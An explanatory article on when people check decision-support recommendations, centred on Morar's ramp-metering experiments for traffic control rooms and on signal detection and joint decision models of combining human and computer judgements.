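# Why people check computer recommendations instead of acting on them

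## The task, the terms and the two ways to read a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes a specific action or judgement, called a recommendation, to a person who then makes the decision. Doctors, fraud investigators and road traffic controllers work with such systems. The person can act on the recommendation straight away or check it first, which means looking at the underlying data to see whether it is right. People often check even when the system is right most of the time, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to find out when they do so and whether it helps.

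For example, an operator in a road traffic control room might see a recommendation on her screen to raise the metering rate at one junction, which would make the traffic light on the slip road let cars through faster. She can press a button to accept it at once, or she can first look at a graph of the cars waiting on the slip road, a map to make sure the recommendation is for the slip road she has in mind, and the picture from the roadside camera. If she accepts at once, she has read the recommendation as advice to act on, whereas if she looks first, she has read it as information to confirm against other reports about the state of the road. She may well press the same button in either case, so a record of her decisions alone would not show how she had read the recommendation.

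Morar's (2018) doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, describes a prototype screen much like this one, with four panels. The first is a graph of the number of cars waiting on the ramp against the rate at which the light releases them, with the latest readings shown as the largest bubbles. The others show a map of the roads around the ramp, a schematic of 17 ramp meters, and the recommendation with two buttons, "accept" and "challenge". Under the simple rule Morar gave participants, the rate should go up if it is low and many cars are waiting, come down if it is high and few cars are waiting, and otherwise stay the same. With that rule, they could check a recommendation by finding the largest bubbles and seeing which quarter of the graph they were in.

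### Control rooms and ramp metering

Operators in a traffic control room monitor a road network and try to keep traffic moving. *User requirements and scenario definition* (Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues, 2014) lists five aims for their work: to make the most of the road's capacity, limit the effect of accidents and debris, help regulate demand, assist the emergency services and keep the public's confidence. Operators learn of problems by camera, telephone, radio or automatic detector. They respond by changing the electronic signs over the road, restricting access to it or sending someone out. Incidents can account for about a quarter of the congestion on major roads, according to a 2009 figure from the UK Highways Agency, so there is good reason to deal with each one fast, and time spent checking a recommendation delays the response.

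Ramp metering uses traffic lights on a slip road to control the rate at which vehicles join a main road. A low rate protects the flow on the main road but lets a queue build up on the ramp, while a high rate clears the ramp but may congest the main road. Canudas de Wit and colleagues measure this balance by the total time spent, which is the time all vehicles spend on the main road plus the time all vehicles spend waiting on the ramps. A computer with live sensor data can estimate that sum for different rates, but an operator with a graph cannot, so she can often see that a proposed rate is sensible without knowing whether it is the best one. Morar's rule ignores the main road, so every proposal is clearly right or wrong, which is convenient for an experiment but makes the task easier than the real job.

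The screen came out of SPEEDD (Scalable Proactive Event-Driven Decision Making), a three-year research project that the European Union funded from February 2014. Its partners, including IBM Research in Haifa, ETH Zurich and the French national research centre CNRS, wanted to forecast events from large streams of data and propose responses in time to be useful. They worked on road traffic and credit card fraud. The University of Birmingham designed and tested the user interfaces. For traffic, the project worked with the Grenoble control room of DIR Centre-Est, a regional French roads authority. Operators there monitor the city's South Ring, which links two motorways in a valley where the mountains leave no room for new roads. When SPEEDD began, the ramp lights followed a fixed timetable, and the operators could only leave them on or switch them off. The project's test scenario had seven ramp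 meters and seven variable speed-limit panels. Canudas de Wit and colleagues placed decision support halfway between no control and full automation, since the system suggests an action but the operator must activate it.

### How a recommendation can be wrong

A recommendation can fail because the reasoning is bad. For example, the sensors correctly report a long queue and a slow light, but the program recommends slowing the light further. An operator who reads the graph will catch this mistake.

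It can also fail when the reasoning is sound but the data are bad. The South Ring scenario relied on 130 magnetic sensors under the road surface, grouped at 19 collection points. Every 15 seconds they sent in vehicle counts, speeds and the share of time that a vehicle was over the sensor. Their reported error was about 1 per cent in tests under fairly ideal conditions, and the Grenoble Traffic Lab, which collects the readings, found errors of 4 per cent or less in normal operation. But some sensors went through spells of very high error, the network lost packets of data, and a broken sensor could leave a gap of hours, days or weeks. Morar also describes a timing fault in which the calculation runs slowly and the screen may show the data for one ramp beside the recommendation for another.

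What a check can achieve depends on which of these has happened. If the graph and the recommendation both draw on the same faulty sensor, they will agree, and an operator who consults the graph will become more confident in a wrong answer. She needs a source independent of the sensor, such as the camera or a colleague at the roadside. In Morar's first experiment, the data fault was visible on the screen, where panels referred to different ramps, but the less accurate participants still mostly missed it when the proposed rate looked right. Some useless outputs come from neither bad reasoning nor bad data. An obstacle detector at Grenoble repeatedly alerted operators to a stopped vehicle that they knew was there for scheduled maintenance, and they had no way to tell the system.

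### Reliability, match and the names for errors

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system's recommendation is correct. If 80 of 100 proposed metering rates are right, reliability is 80 per cent. Experimenters can set this number, but an operator usually has to guess it from experience. That is hard on a busy road, where the effect of a wrong rate can look a lot like ordinary traffic.

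Decision match is the share of cases in which the person's decision is the same as the recommendation. It is easy to measure and easy to misread. Imagine three operators who each receive those 100 proposals:

| What the operator does | Decision match | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every proposal without looking | 100% | 80% |
| Checks every proposal and makes no mistakes | 80% | 100% |
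| Ignores the proposals, works out every rate alone and makes no mistakes | 80% | 100% |

The operator who checks everything and the operator who ignores the system produce the same figures. Only a record of what they looked at could tell them apart, and even that would be hard to interpret because both look at the graph. Morar treated decision match as an indirect measure of reliance on the computer and also listed measures of information search, such as eye movements and the number of extra information windows a person opened.

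Automation bias means following a recommendation instead of looking for information oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, the panel recommends a lower rate when the ramp is already full, and the operator accepts it without looking at the graph. The bias can also occur when the system gives no alert. If a detector misses a stalled car, the operator may miss it too, even though the car is plainly visible on the camera feed.

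Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants. After a month of good proposals, an operator stops opening the graph, although one proposal in ten is still wrong. She is complacent even if no bad rate comes up during her shift, because the term describes how often she checks rather than any single decision. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Control room operators work under these conditions daily. The word "warrants" makes the definition awkward to apply, because calling an operator complacent requires some standard for how much checking would have been enough.

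Disuse, the opposite failing, is ignoring or overriding a system that would have improved the result. False alarms are a common cause. An operator who has seen too many of them rejects every proposed rate and leaves the ramp on its old timetable, so drivers queue for longer than they need to. Checking is not disuse, because an operator who looks at the graph and then accepts the proposal has used the system and only taken a few seconds longer.

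### Where the distinction comes from

In 1985, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* already made an explicit contrast between machines that give answers and machines that supply information. Woods criticised a common way of building expert systems, programs meant to match a human specialist, and illustrated it with an imaginary "computer consultant". The machine controls which data the user must enter, then produces a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of that solution. The user then accepts or overrides the solution. The user's role is to gather data for the machine and filter out its poor solutions.

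Woods thought the filter's job was a bad one, because the user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only say yes or no. He saw a danger that some people in this position would reject everything, perhaps after finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, and that others would stop deciding for themselves, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the computer would be too serious for them. Later researchers would recognise the first habit as disuse and the second as something close to automation bias. Woods also worried that people who no longer solved problems themselves would lose the skill to recognise a bad solution.

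Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people do this filtering, and he proposed to study it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer picks out a signal from noise. The theory describes performance with two quantities, sensitivity and the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or system tells signal from noise, which for a filter means telling correct proposals from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a proposal, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. Two operators with the same sensitivity but different criteria can therefore accept very different numbers of proposals.

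One plausible way to filter recommendations is to work out one's own answer and compare it with the machine's. Woods objected that the person then duplicates the machine's work, when the two might have contributed different things. He wanted designers to judge the person and the machine together, by whether they did better than either could alone. Reaching a decision by combining the judgements of two parties, here a person and a computer, is usually called joint decision making.

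Woods preferred an arrangement in which the human problem solver is in charge and the consultant is a resource, more like a member of staff. He supported this with models of two decision makers in series, in which an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person weighs it alongside their own reading of the data. He concluded that the monitor's output is "better thought of as information, in the sense of evidence or testimony". In these models, the evidence rapidly loses value if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting an event, even when its sensitivity is good. For example, an operator learns little from the alerts of an obstacle detector that flags almost anything on the hard shoulder, even though the detector may miss nothing.

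Woods based this argument on those models and on studies of people who gave advice to other people, not on an experiment of his own. He left readers to judge how closely his imaginary consultant resembled the real systems of the time. His contrast is about what designers build, whereas the two readings are about what users do with a recommendation, and users may not use it as the design intends. Morar's screen, with its "accept" and "challenge" buttons, puts the operator in the role of a filter, but she can still study the graph first, form her own view of the ramp and count the proposal as one piece of evidence among several.

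Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered more exact terms, dividing the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, and the model was meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far. On the South Ring, sensors under the road acquire information, and a program analyses it by turning the readings into traffic densities. A program that proposes a metering rate selects an action. With decision support, the action waits for the operator, whereas a fully automated system carries it out without waiting.

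The scheme separates analysis, such as "there are many cars on this ramp and the light is slow", from a selected action, such as "raise the rate". A single panel on a screen can easily blur the two. An operator who reads the proposed rate as information to confirm treats it as a hint that the ramp is probably filling up, and then checks whether it is. The scheme also helps locate faults. A dead sensor, for example, is a failure in acquiring information, which even a perfect method for choosing rates will not repair.

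Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and can make new demands on the operator. Grenoble's operators, for example, had never adjusted a metering rate, so a system that proposed rates would give them the new task of deciding whether the computer's rate was right, rather than taking over an old one.

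## Theory: when checking a recommendation is worth the effort

An operator has a reason to check a system's recommendations if the system is sometimes wrong, but checking takes time and she can make mistakes of her own. A short calculation can show whether she should check, based on how reliable the system is, how good she is at checking, how long a check takes and how serious a wrong decision would be.

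### A rule for a single check

Let r be the system's reliability and L the loss from a wrong decision. Let k be the effort one check takes, in the same units as L. A check catches a wrong recommendation with probability d and leads the operator to reject a correct one with probability f.

If she accepts without looking, she is wrong whenever the system is wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − r)L. If she checks, she pays k every time and can still go wrong in two ways. She misses an error with probability (1 − r)(1 − d), and she throws out a correct recommendation with probability rf. Her expected loss is then k + [(1 − r)(1 − d) + rf]L. Checking pays when this is less than (1 − r)L, which simplifies to:

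k < [(1 − r)d − rf]L

The term in brackets is the share of decisions that checking corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. The table shows this difference for a checker who catches nine in ten errors (d = 0.9) and wrongly rejects one in twenty correct recommendations (f = 0.05). These rates are made up for illustration.

| Reliability | Errors caught per 100 | Correct recommendations rejected per 100 | Bracket | Bracket for a perfect checker |
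|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 4.75 | −0.0025 | 0.05 |

To convert the bracket into time, suppose that a wrong metering rate does as much harm as losing ten minutes of the operator's time. At 80 per cent reliability, a check is worth making if it takes less than 84 seconds. At 90 per cent, the limit is 27 seconds. At 95 per cent, checking does harm even if it takes no time, because she rejects slightly more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Checking that takes no time starts to do harm when r exceeds d/(d + f), which here is about 94.7 per cent.

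For a perfect checker (d = 1, f = 0) there is no such switch. The bracket becomes 1 − r, which is positive at every reliability below 100 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, she gains from any check that takes less than six seconds. A perfect checker therefore only needs the check to be quick enough, while a fallible one also needs judgement good enough to improve on the system's. Participants who used Morar's simple rule could come close to perfect checking when the data on the screen were sound. An operator who has to judge the effect of a ramp on a whole motorway cannot, so what makes sense for those participants may not make sense for the operator.

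The rule also provides a standard for judging whether an operator is complacent. With the figures above, an operator who skips a 20-second check is complacent at 80 per cent reliability but sensible at 95 per cent. But it seems unfair to call her complacent if she had no way of knowing the figures. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) argues more generally that researchers can attribute poor decisions in experiments to bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the best choice. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 met this condition.

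*Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves at work, derives a similar threshold: an error rate below which checking is not worth the effort. In its model, the worker chooses how long to check, and the best checking time never falls as the error rate she expects rises. Above the threshold, a worker who judges the error rate correctly keeps checking until the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold. She therefore lets through the same share of defects however good the AI is, though she spends less time checking a better one. If checking takes less effort, the threshold falls and she lets fewer defects through.

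### What the rule leaves out

At 95 per cent reliability, the rule treats a check that takes no effort as harmful only because it assumes that the operator acts on every rejection. In the table, she rejects 9.25 recommendations in every 100, and 4.75 of those, or about 51 per cent, are correct. If she knew this, she would accept those recommendations anyway, and the check would have no effect. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for software agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. Outside a certain range of stakes, the agent's best action is the same whatever the check shows, so checking uses resources without any benefit.

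The rule also assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong rate already knows the right one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the effort of redoing the work after finding an error. At 80 per cent reliability, the operator in the table rejects 22 recommendations in 100. If she takes another minute each time to work out her own rate, that adds an average of about 13 seconds per recommendation checked, and the longest worthwhile check falls from 84 seconds to 71. In the same model, checks vary in depth. A quick check finds obvious errors, while a deeper one might mean recalculating the answer independently or asking an expert.

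Checking is also more valuable when an early mistake can ruin later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models tasks of this kind, in which an AI agent carries out many steps. When each step has a 70 per cent chance or less of being right, the model places a check after nearly every step. At 70 per cent, five independent steps all succeed only about 17 per cent of the time.

A harder problem is that the operator has to know r. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, told some participants what it was, but an operator at work has to learn it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lets its simulated users do the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. If they accept without checking, they get a noisier signal that makes the AI look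 better than it is. A check that is not worth the effort for the current case may therefore still be worth making, because what the operator learns about the AI applies to later cases.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, had already built this kind of learning into a model of when operators switch between automatic and manual control. They distinguished systems whose performance is always visible from those whose performance is visible only during use. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even when she does not act on it, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. In their model, the operator's belief about the system moves towards the truth when information about it is available and drifts back to her initial belief when it is not. Her preference for automatic or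 manual control builds up gradually, and she switches only when it crosses a threshold, so a single fault does not necessarily make her switch.

None of this shows that people make such calculations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, at least roughly. On this account, an explanation of the AI's answer will reduce overreliance only if it makes the answer easier to check, which might be why explanations did not help in earlier studies.

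### Checking as a series of looks

An operator's checks are seldom fixed in advance. For example, she looks at the graph and decides from it whether to check the camera too. Acharya, Howes, Baber and Marshall, at Birmingham, studied this kind of behaviour in *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018). They argued that a person who disagrees with a recommendation, or suspects the analysis behind it, has to work out how best to use it, and that she has options besides ignoring or rejecting it. They modelled how people search for information and make decisions at different levels of information reliability, and concluded that it makes sense to change strategy as reliability changes.

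In a sequential decision model called a partially observable Markov decision process, a person acts step by step without ever seeing the true state of the world. At each step she either gathers more information, which takes time or effort, or makes her final decision. Each observation changes her belief about the true state, and the best strategy specifies what to do for every belief she might hold.

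Howes, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Interaction as an emergent property of a Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, explain the approach with a model of credit card fraud detection. The model came out of the SPEEDD project and appeared in *A cognitive model of how people make decisions through interaction* (2017). An analyst has to block or allow a transaction. Nine cues on the screen, such as the amount, each point to fraud or to normal use, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible states. The analyst has 11 possible actions: look at one of the nine cues, block, or allow. The best cue has a validity of 0.85 and the worst ones 0.55. Looking at a cue takes time, and a wrong decision loses about as much time as another trial takes, because participants had to complete 100 correct trials as quickly as they could.

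A learning program found the best strategy by simulating the task over and over. The strategy combined several of the better cues, whereas simpler theories of decision making would have the analyst use only the best cue or add up all nine. It also depended on how much effort it took to see each cue. The model correctly predicted that people would look at more cues when they were in plain view as text (about 6.2 on average) than when people had to click on each one and wait a second and a half (about four).

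That model has no computer recommendation, but a recommendation can serve as one more cue, with validity r. These numbers are again made up, not taken from the 2018 model. Suppose a metering rate should go either up or down, with even odds beforehand, and the system recommends raising it. The operator can look at the graph and then the camera. Each is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

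At 80 per cent reliability, the odds that the recommendation is right start at 4 to 1. If the graph contradicts it, those odds are divided by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which leaves the recommendation with only a 41 per cent chance of being right. She should overrule it or keep looking. At 95 per cent reliability, the odds start at 19 to 1, and the recommendation still has a 77 per cent chance of being right after the graph contradicts it. In this set-up, a single look can justify overruling a recommendation only if the look is more reliable than the system.

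Looking at the graph is therefore pointless at 95 per cent reliability if it is her only check, but it can be worthwhile as the first of two. If she turns to the camera only when the graph disagrees with the system, and overrules the system only when both disagree with it, her errors fall from 5 in 100 to about 3.5. She needs the camera in fewer than one case in five. A rule that considers only a single check would miss this gain. As the system becomes more reliable, she needs more than one piece of contrary evidence to justify overruling it. Eventually, if looking takes any time or effort, she does best to accept the recommendation without checking.

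Something similar is true of checking AI models' reasoning. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers two checks, one that takes few resources and gives a score, and another that takes more but settles the matter. The best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores, and use the second check only for scores in between.

### The best that two judges can do

In these examples each look gave a yes or no, but evidence often comes in degrees, as when a queue is slightly too long or far too long. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how well a person and a system would do if they pooled such evidence perfectly. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) applied the theory to people working with an automated aid.

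Each judge, human or machine, receives a noisy reading of every case. Readings are higher on average when a signal is present, and d′ is the size of that difference in units of the noise. The best joint decision uses a weighted sum of the two readings, with each judge's weight proportional to that judge's d′. If the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the other, then:

team d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

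The squares come from using d′₁ and d′₂ as weights. The average difference in the weighted sum is then d′₁² + d′₂², and the standard deviation of its noise is the square root of that. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

In Bartlett and McCarley's task, participants judged whether a speckled image had more orange or more blue in it. The aid had a d′ of 3, which made it right 93 per cent of the time. Working alone in the first experiment, participants called 82 per cent of the orange images orange, and 14 per cent of the blue ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2, or roughly 84 per cent correct. The formula gives a team d′ of √(9 + 4), about 3.6, which is about 96 per cent correct. So a person who is clearly less accurate than the aid could still reduce errors from about 7 in 100 to fewer than 4. Participants using the aid fell well short of this, as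 did those in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024).

If the same person judged every image herself and overruled the aid whenever they disagreed, the team would be right 84 per cent of the time, nine percentage points less than the aid alone. She can improve on the aid only by treating both judgements as evidence and giving more weight to the more accurate one.

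If the aid gives only a yes or a no, she can still do this by changing how much evidence she requires. Bartlett and McCarley describe a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin in which the operator needs less evidence to report a signal after a "yes" from the aid and more after a "no". The more reliable the aid, the larger this shift should be. If signals are as common as non-signals and the aid is 93 per cent reliable, her own evidence should favour the opposite answer by more than 13 to 1 before she overrules it. With an 80 per cent reliable aid, the threshold is 4 to 1.

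The benchmark does not include effort. To raise accuracy from 93 to 96 per cent, a person has to judge every image themselves, which adds about 3 correct decisions per 100. If avoiding one error is worth ten minutes of work, this gain justifies about 19 seconds of extra work per case.

The benefit of checking also depends heavily on how independent the two readings are. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the best possible team d′ in this example drops from 3.6 to about 3.06, hardly better than the aid alone. At a correlation of two-thirds, the person adds nothing. An operator and a program that rely on the same road sensors could easily have noise this correlated, even if both use the sensor data well.

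### What people share when they decide together

To pool evidence perfectly, each judge must pass on both their reading and how noisy it is, which two people talking may not be able to do. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) investigated what people do pass on, and later helped to inspire Morar's traffic experiments.

Pairs of participants watched two brief displays of six striped patches each. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. They then shared their choices and, if they disagreed, talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers measured sensitivity by s, the slope of a curve, which shows how sharply a person's choices change with contrast. They compared four models of what the pair might be doing. The last two columns of the table show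 my side-by-side examples for invented pairs.

| What the pair does | Joint sensitivity | Members at 3 and 2 | Members at 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Shares confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| Shares the full evidence | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 3.61 | 3.16 |

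The confidence model fitted best. In it, each person conveys how likely they think they are to be right, and the pair goes with the more confident member. The pair's sensitivity is then (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes that measure each member's sensitivity. This is higher than the better member's sensitivity only if the weaker member's is more than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the stronger member's. Below that, the pair does worse than its better member would alone, even if both people report their confidence accurately, because someone with noisy vision sometimes feels sure by accident and the formula gives that feeling too much weight.

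The experiments supported this fairly well. In the first, 15 pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials. The benefit disappeared on those trials, and most pairs whose sensitivities differed by more than the limit did worse than their better member. In the third, people could share only their choices. The pairs no longer beat their better member, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. In the fourth, they could talk but never learned whether they were right, and the benefit returned. The researchers could not rule out that pairs shared the full evidence and used it badly, though they never heard anyone describe contrast and reliability separately. They also left open whether the limit holds for other kinds of joint decisions.

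Combining two people's answers may improve accuracy even when they don't talk to each other. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same kind of task alone and rate their confidence. He then grouped their results into 19 pairs and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. The pairs got 69.88 per cent right, compared with 67.82 per cent for their better members, and 18 of the 19 pairs showed this benefit. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.88 per cent.

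The method failed on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat had included pairs of lines and shapes that tend to mislead the eye. On these, the more confident answer was right only 19.87 per cent of the time, compared with 26.60 per cent for the better member and 31.89 per cent for the less confident answer. Koriat explains that confidence follows what most people would say, which is usually but not always correct. For example, people who wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia are likely to be surer than those who correctly name Canberra.

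Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) then compared Koriat's method with the decisions of 29 real pairs in *Does interaction matter?*. The method, which takes the more confident answer, helped only if the weaker member had more than about 60 per cent of the stronger member's sensitivity. It did as well as the real decisions for well-matched pairs, but the real decisions were better when the weaker member had less than about 80 per cent of the stronger member's sensitivity. The pairs seem to have noticed whose confidence was more informative, because they more often followed the member whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. About half of the pairs could only see each other's confidence on a scale, while the others could also talk, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

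### When one of the partners is a computer

That last result is encouraging for decision support, since a computer can show its confidence as a number on a scale. But an operator who sees only a recommendation is in roughly the same position as Bahrami and colleagues' third group, with a choice and no measure of confidence in it. She may learn how reliable the system is on average, and so whether to prefer its judgement to her own in general, but she still won't know which recommendations to doubt.

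Adding a number does not entirely solve this. Over many trials, two people working together can each learn to discount a partner who is always sure. An operator can do the same with a computer if she finds out often enough who was right, but on a busy road she may not get that feedback. Also, if the system takes no account of her confidence, only she can adjust. She alone combines the two judgements, so an error in how she weighs them directly affects the decision.

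The order of events also differs. Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out that in most studies of pairs, each person chose between two alternatives before any exchange. A traffic operator usually sees the recommendation before she has formed a view of the ramp, and it may influence where she looks and how she interprets what she sees. If so, her judgement is less independent of the system's than the formulas assume. This kind of dependence can reduce the benefit of combining judgements. Koriat combined two answers that the same person gave a week apart. These answers correlated at 0.63, against 0.02 for answers from two different people. On questions that most people get right, choosing the more confident answer produced a gain of 2.68 percentage points when both answers came from the same person, compared with 6.62 when they came from two people.

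There is also no reason to expect an operator and a computer to be well matched. The operator cannot estimate total time spent across a road network from a graph, and the program may have no data on a lorry that has just shed its load. Each could be far better than the other on different cases, so a single ratio of sensitivities would describe the pair badly. This difference could help them, because two people often fall for the same illusion and both become confident, whereas a program that uses different data may be right in exactly the cases that mislead people.

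## Laboratory experiments on road traffic management

Morar ran three experiments at Birmingham in which people received a computer's advice on ramp metering and could also see the data behind it. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could judge the computer's reliability only by comparing its advice with the data. Most participants clearly did more than press the button the computer proposed. It is less clear whether they checked its proposals or worked out each answer independently.

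### Accepting or challenging a proposed rate

The first experiment used the four-panel screen with the "accept" and "challenge" buttons. Three traffic control experts from Grenoble did the task, followed by 17 second-year engineering students. Each person had two practice trials and then saw 32 recommendations in random order, which took between two and five minutes.

In some trials, Morar made the proposed rate inconsistent with the graph or had the panels refer to different ramps. Eight trials had no fault, eight had only a wrong rate, eight had only mismatched panels, and eight had both faults. Participants were to accept a recommendation only if the rate was right and all four panels showed the same ramp number. Accepting was therefore correct in a quarter of the trials, and Morar puts the computer's reliability at 25 per cent, although the proposed rate fitted the graph in half the trials.

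The experts got 97, 100 and 97 per cent of the trials right. Morar left out one student who had misunderstood the task. The other 16 students scored between 69 and 100 per cent. Three of them did as well as the experts, and the rest scored below 95 per cent.

These 13 weaker students did well on three of the four kinds of trial, accepting sound recommendations and challenging wrong rates. But when the rate was right and only the ramp numbers disagreed, they responded correctly in about one trial in eight. The standard deviation was 2.4 trials out of eight, so most probably caught none of these faults and a few caught several. When both faults were present, a student could challenge correctly without noticing the ramp numbers, because the graph was already reason enough. A student who read the graph perfectly but never compared the ramp numbers would score 75 per cent overall.

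Sorting students by their scores guarantees a gap between the groups, but it does not explain why the gap came almost entirely from one kind of trial. The weaker students evidently compared the proposed rate with the graph but left out the other check. The instructions told the students to make both checks and explained how, so this does not show that people check recommendations of their own accord.

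Morar suggests that students expected the computer to fail at the harder job of choosing a rate, but not at the easier one of using data from the right ramp. The thesis also compares the students with radiologists who stop searching an image once they have found one abnormality. The comparison is loose, because the students stopped after finding nothing wrong. Some may have forgotten one of the two rules, since they had only two practice trials and no feedback.

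Another explanation in the thesis is that the computer, which was right only a quarter of the time, made the students perform worse. It draws on Bahrami and colleagues' finding that a much weaker partner can lower a pair's performance. But a general decline should have produced errors on every kind of trial, and the students' errors were concentrated where the computer's proposed rate was correct. The experiment also had no condition in which students worked without recommendations, so it cannot show whether the computer made them worse.

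The decision times are consistent with participants making only one check, comparing the rate with the graph. Half of the participants had a median time below 4.6 seconds, and Morar found no significant difference in time between accepting and challenging. Someone who makes both checks can challenge as soon as she finds a fault but has to finish both before she accepts, so accepting should take her longer. If she makes only one check, the two responses should take about the same time.

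Eye tracking of seven students, five from the weaker group and two from the stronger, showed that both groups usually looked at nearly all the panels. The weaker students spent a much larger share of their time on the graph, while the two stronger ones divided their time about equally between the graph, the map and the schematic. The weaker students therefore looked at the panels they needed, but missed the mismatched ramp numbers because they either looked too briefly to read them or did not compare them.

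Morar also concludes that the stronger students adapted their search to the trial. They switched between panels about seven times before correctly accepting a recommendation but only twice before wrongly accepting one, whereas the weaker students switched about five times regardless of the outcome. However, the two-switch figure comes from at most one trial, because two of the three stronger students made no mistakes and the other made only one.

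### Answering before or after the computer

In the second experiment, participants chose a change to the metering rate themselves instead of accepting or challenging the computer's proposal. The computer's suggestion appeared before they answered on half of the trials and after they answered on the other half. They then chose "your answer" or "computer suggestion" as the final answer. On half of the trials, they also had to pick a reason for their answer from a list, and the computer gave a reason for its own. Morar meant these reasons to stand in for the conversations between partners in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments.

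The computer's reliability was either 25 or 81.25 per cent. As before, it could fail by proposing the wrong change or by using data from the wrong ramp. Twenty-three undergraduates took part at the same time in a computer laboratory, and each had 128 trials over about an hour. Four did not attempt every condition, so the analysis covers the other 19. Morar also removed unusually slow responses, about 12 per cent of the trials.

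Giving a reason added about three and a half seconds to the typical decision, but neither reliability nor the order of answers had a significant effect on time. The averages were:

| Task | 25% reliability | 81% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, person answers first | 6.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Decision only, computer answers first | 6.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Decision and reason, person answers first | 10.8 s | 10.6 s |
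| Decision and reason, computer answers first | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |

Participants were not quicker when the computer was 81 per cent reliable, even when its answer came first. This suggests that they kept looking at the data even though the computer was usually right.

On average, participants were right in 90.0 per cent of trials when the computer was less reliable and 94.0 per cent when it was more reliable, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores varied much more between people when the computer was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points compared with 8.4. Morar suggests that some participants may not have noticed how unreliable the computer was.

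When the computer was 81 per cent reliable, participants were slightly less accurate if they had to give reasons than if they only had to decide, mainly when the computer answered first. In that case, median accuracy was 93.75 per cent with reasons, or one wrong answer in 16, and 100 per cent without. Morar had expected giving reasons to improve accuracy by making people think twice. Some participants said afterwards that filling in the form had felt like a separate task.

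#### Did people accept wrong suggestions?

*Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017) reports a version of this experiment. The accuracy figures show that participants did not usually follow bad advice, but the abstract could easily be read as saying they did. It states that when the computer was highly reliable, participants tended to accept its suggestion "even if this was incorrect".

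At 81 per cent reliability, the computer was at fault in 18.75 per cent of trials, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong that often. Participants were wrong in about 6 per cent. Even if all their errors fell on trials where the computer was at fault, they caught about two thirds of its faults. If they also made some errors when the computer was right, they caught more. This estimate assumes that removing the slow trials left the proportion of faulty ones about the same.

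People may still have accepted a larger share of wrong suggestions when the computer was more reliable. By the same reasoning, they accepted at most about 13 per cent of the wrong suggestions at 25 per cent reliability, but could have accepted anywhere from none to a third at 81 per cent. Morar reports accuracy only for all trials together, not for the trials with wrong suggestions alone, so the results don't show whether the share rose.

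Morar also cites as evidence of conformity that a quarter of the decision match scores at high reliability were above 85 per cent, when a participant who was always right should match the computer only 81.25 per cent of the time. But removing slow trials could produce the higher figure without any copying. The computer was right in 13 of the 16 trials in a block. If a participant answered all 16 correctly and one slow trial in which the computer was wrong was removed, the match score would be 13 out of 15, or about 87 per cent.

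#### What the order of answers reveals

Median decision match equalled the computer's reliability at both settings, 25 per cent and 81.25 per cent. Morar took this as a sign that people can judge how reliable a computer is without feedback and rely on it accordingly.

However, on half of the trials participants answered before they saw the computer's answer, so they could not have been relying on it. Morar found no effect of this order on how often the two answers matched, and the match rate followed the computer's reliability about as closely when the suggestion was hidden as when it was visible. This is probably because people who usually get the right answer will agree with a computer about as often as it is right, whether or not they pay attention to it.

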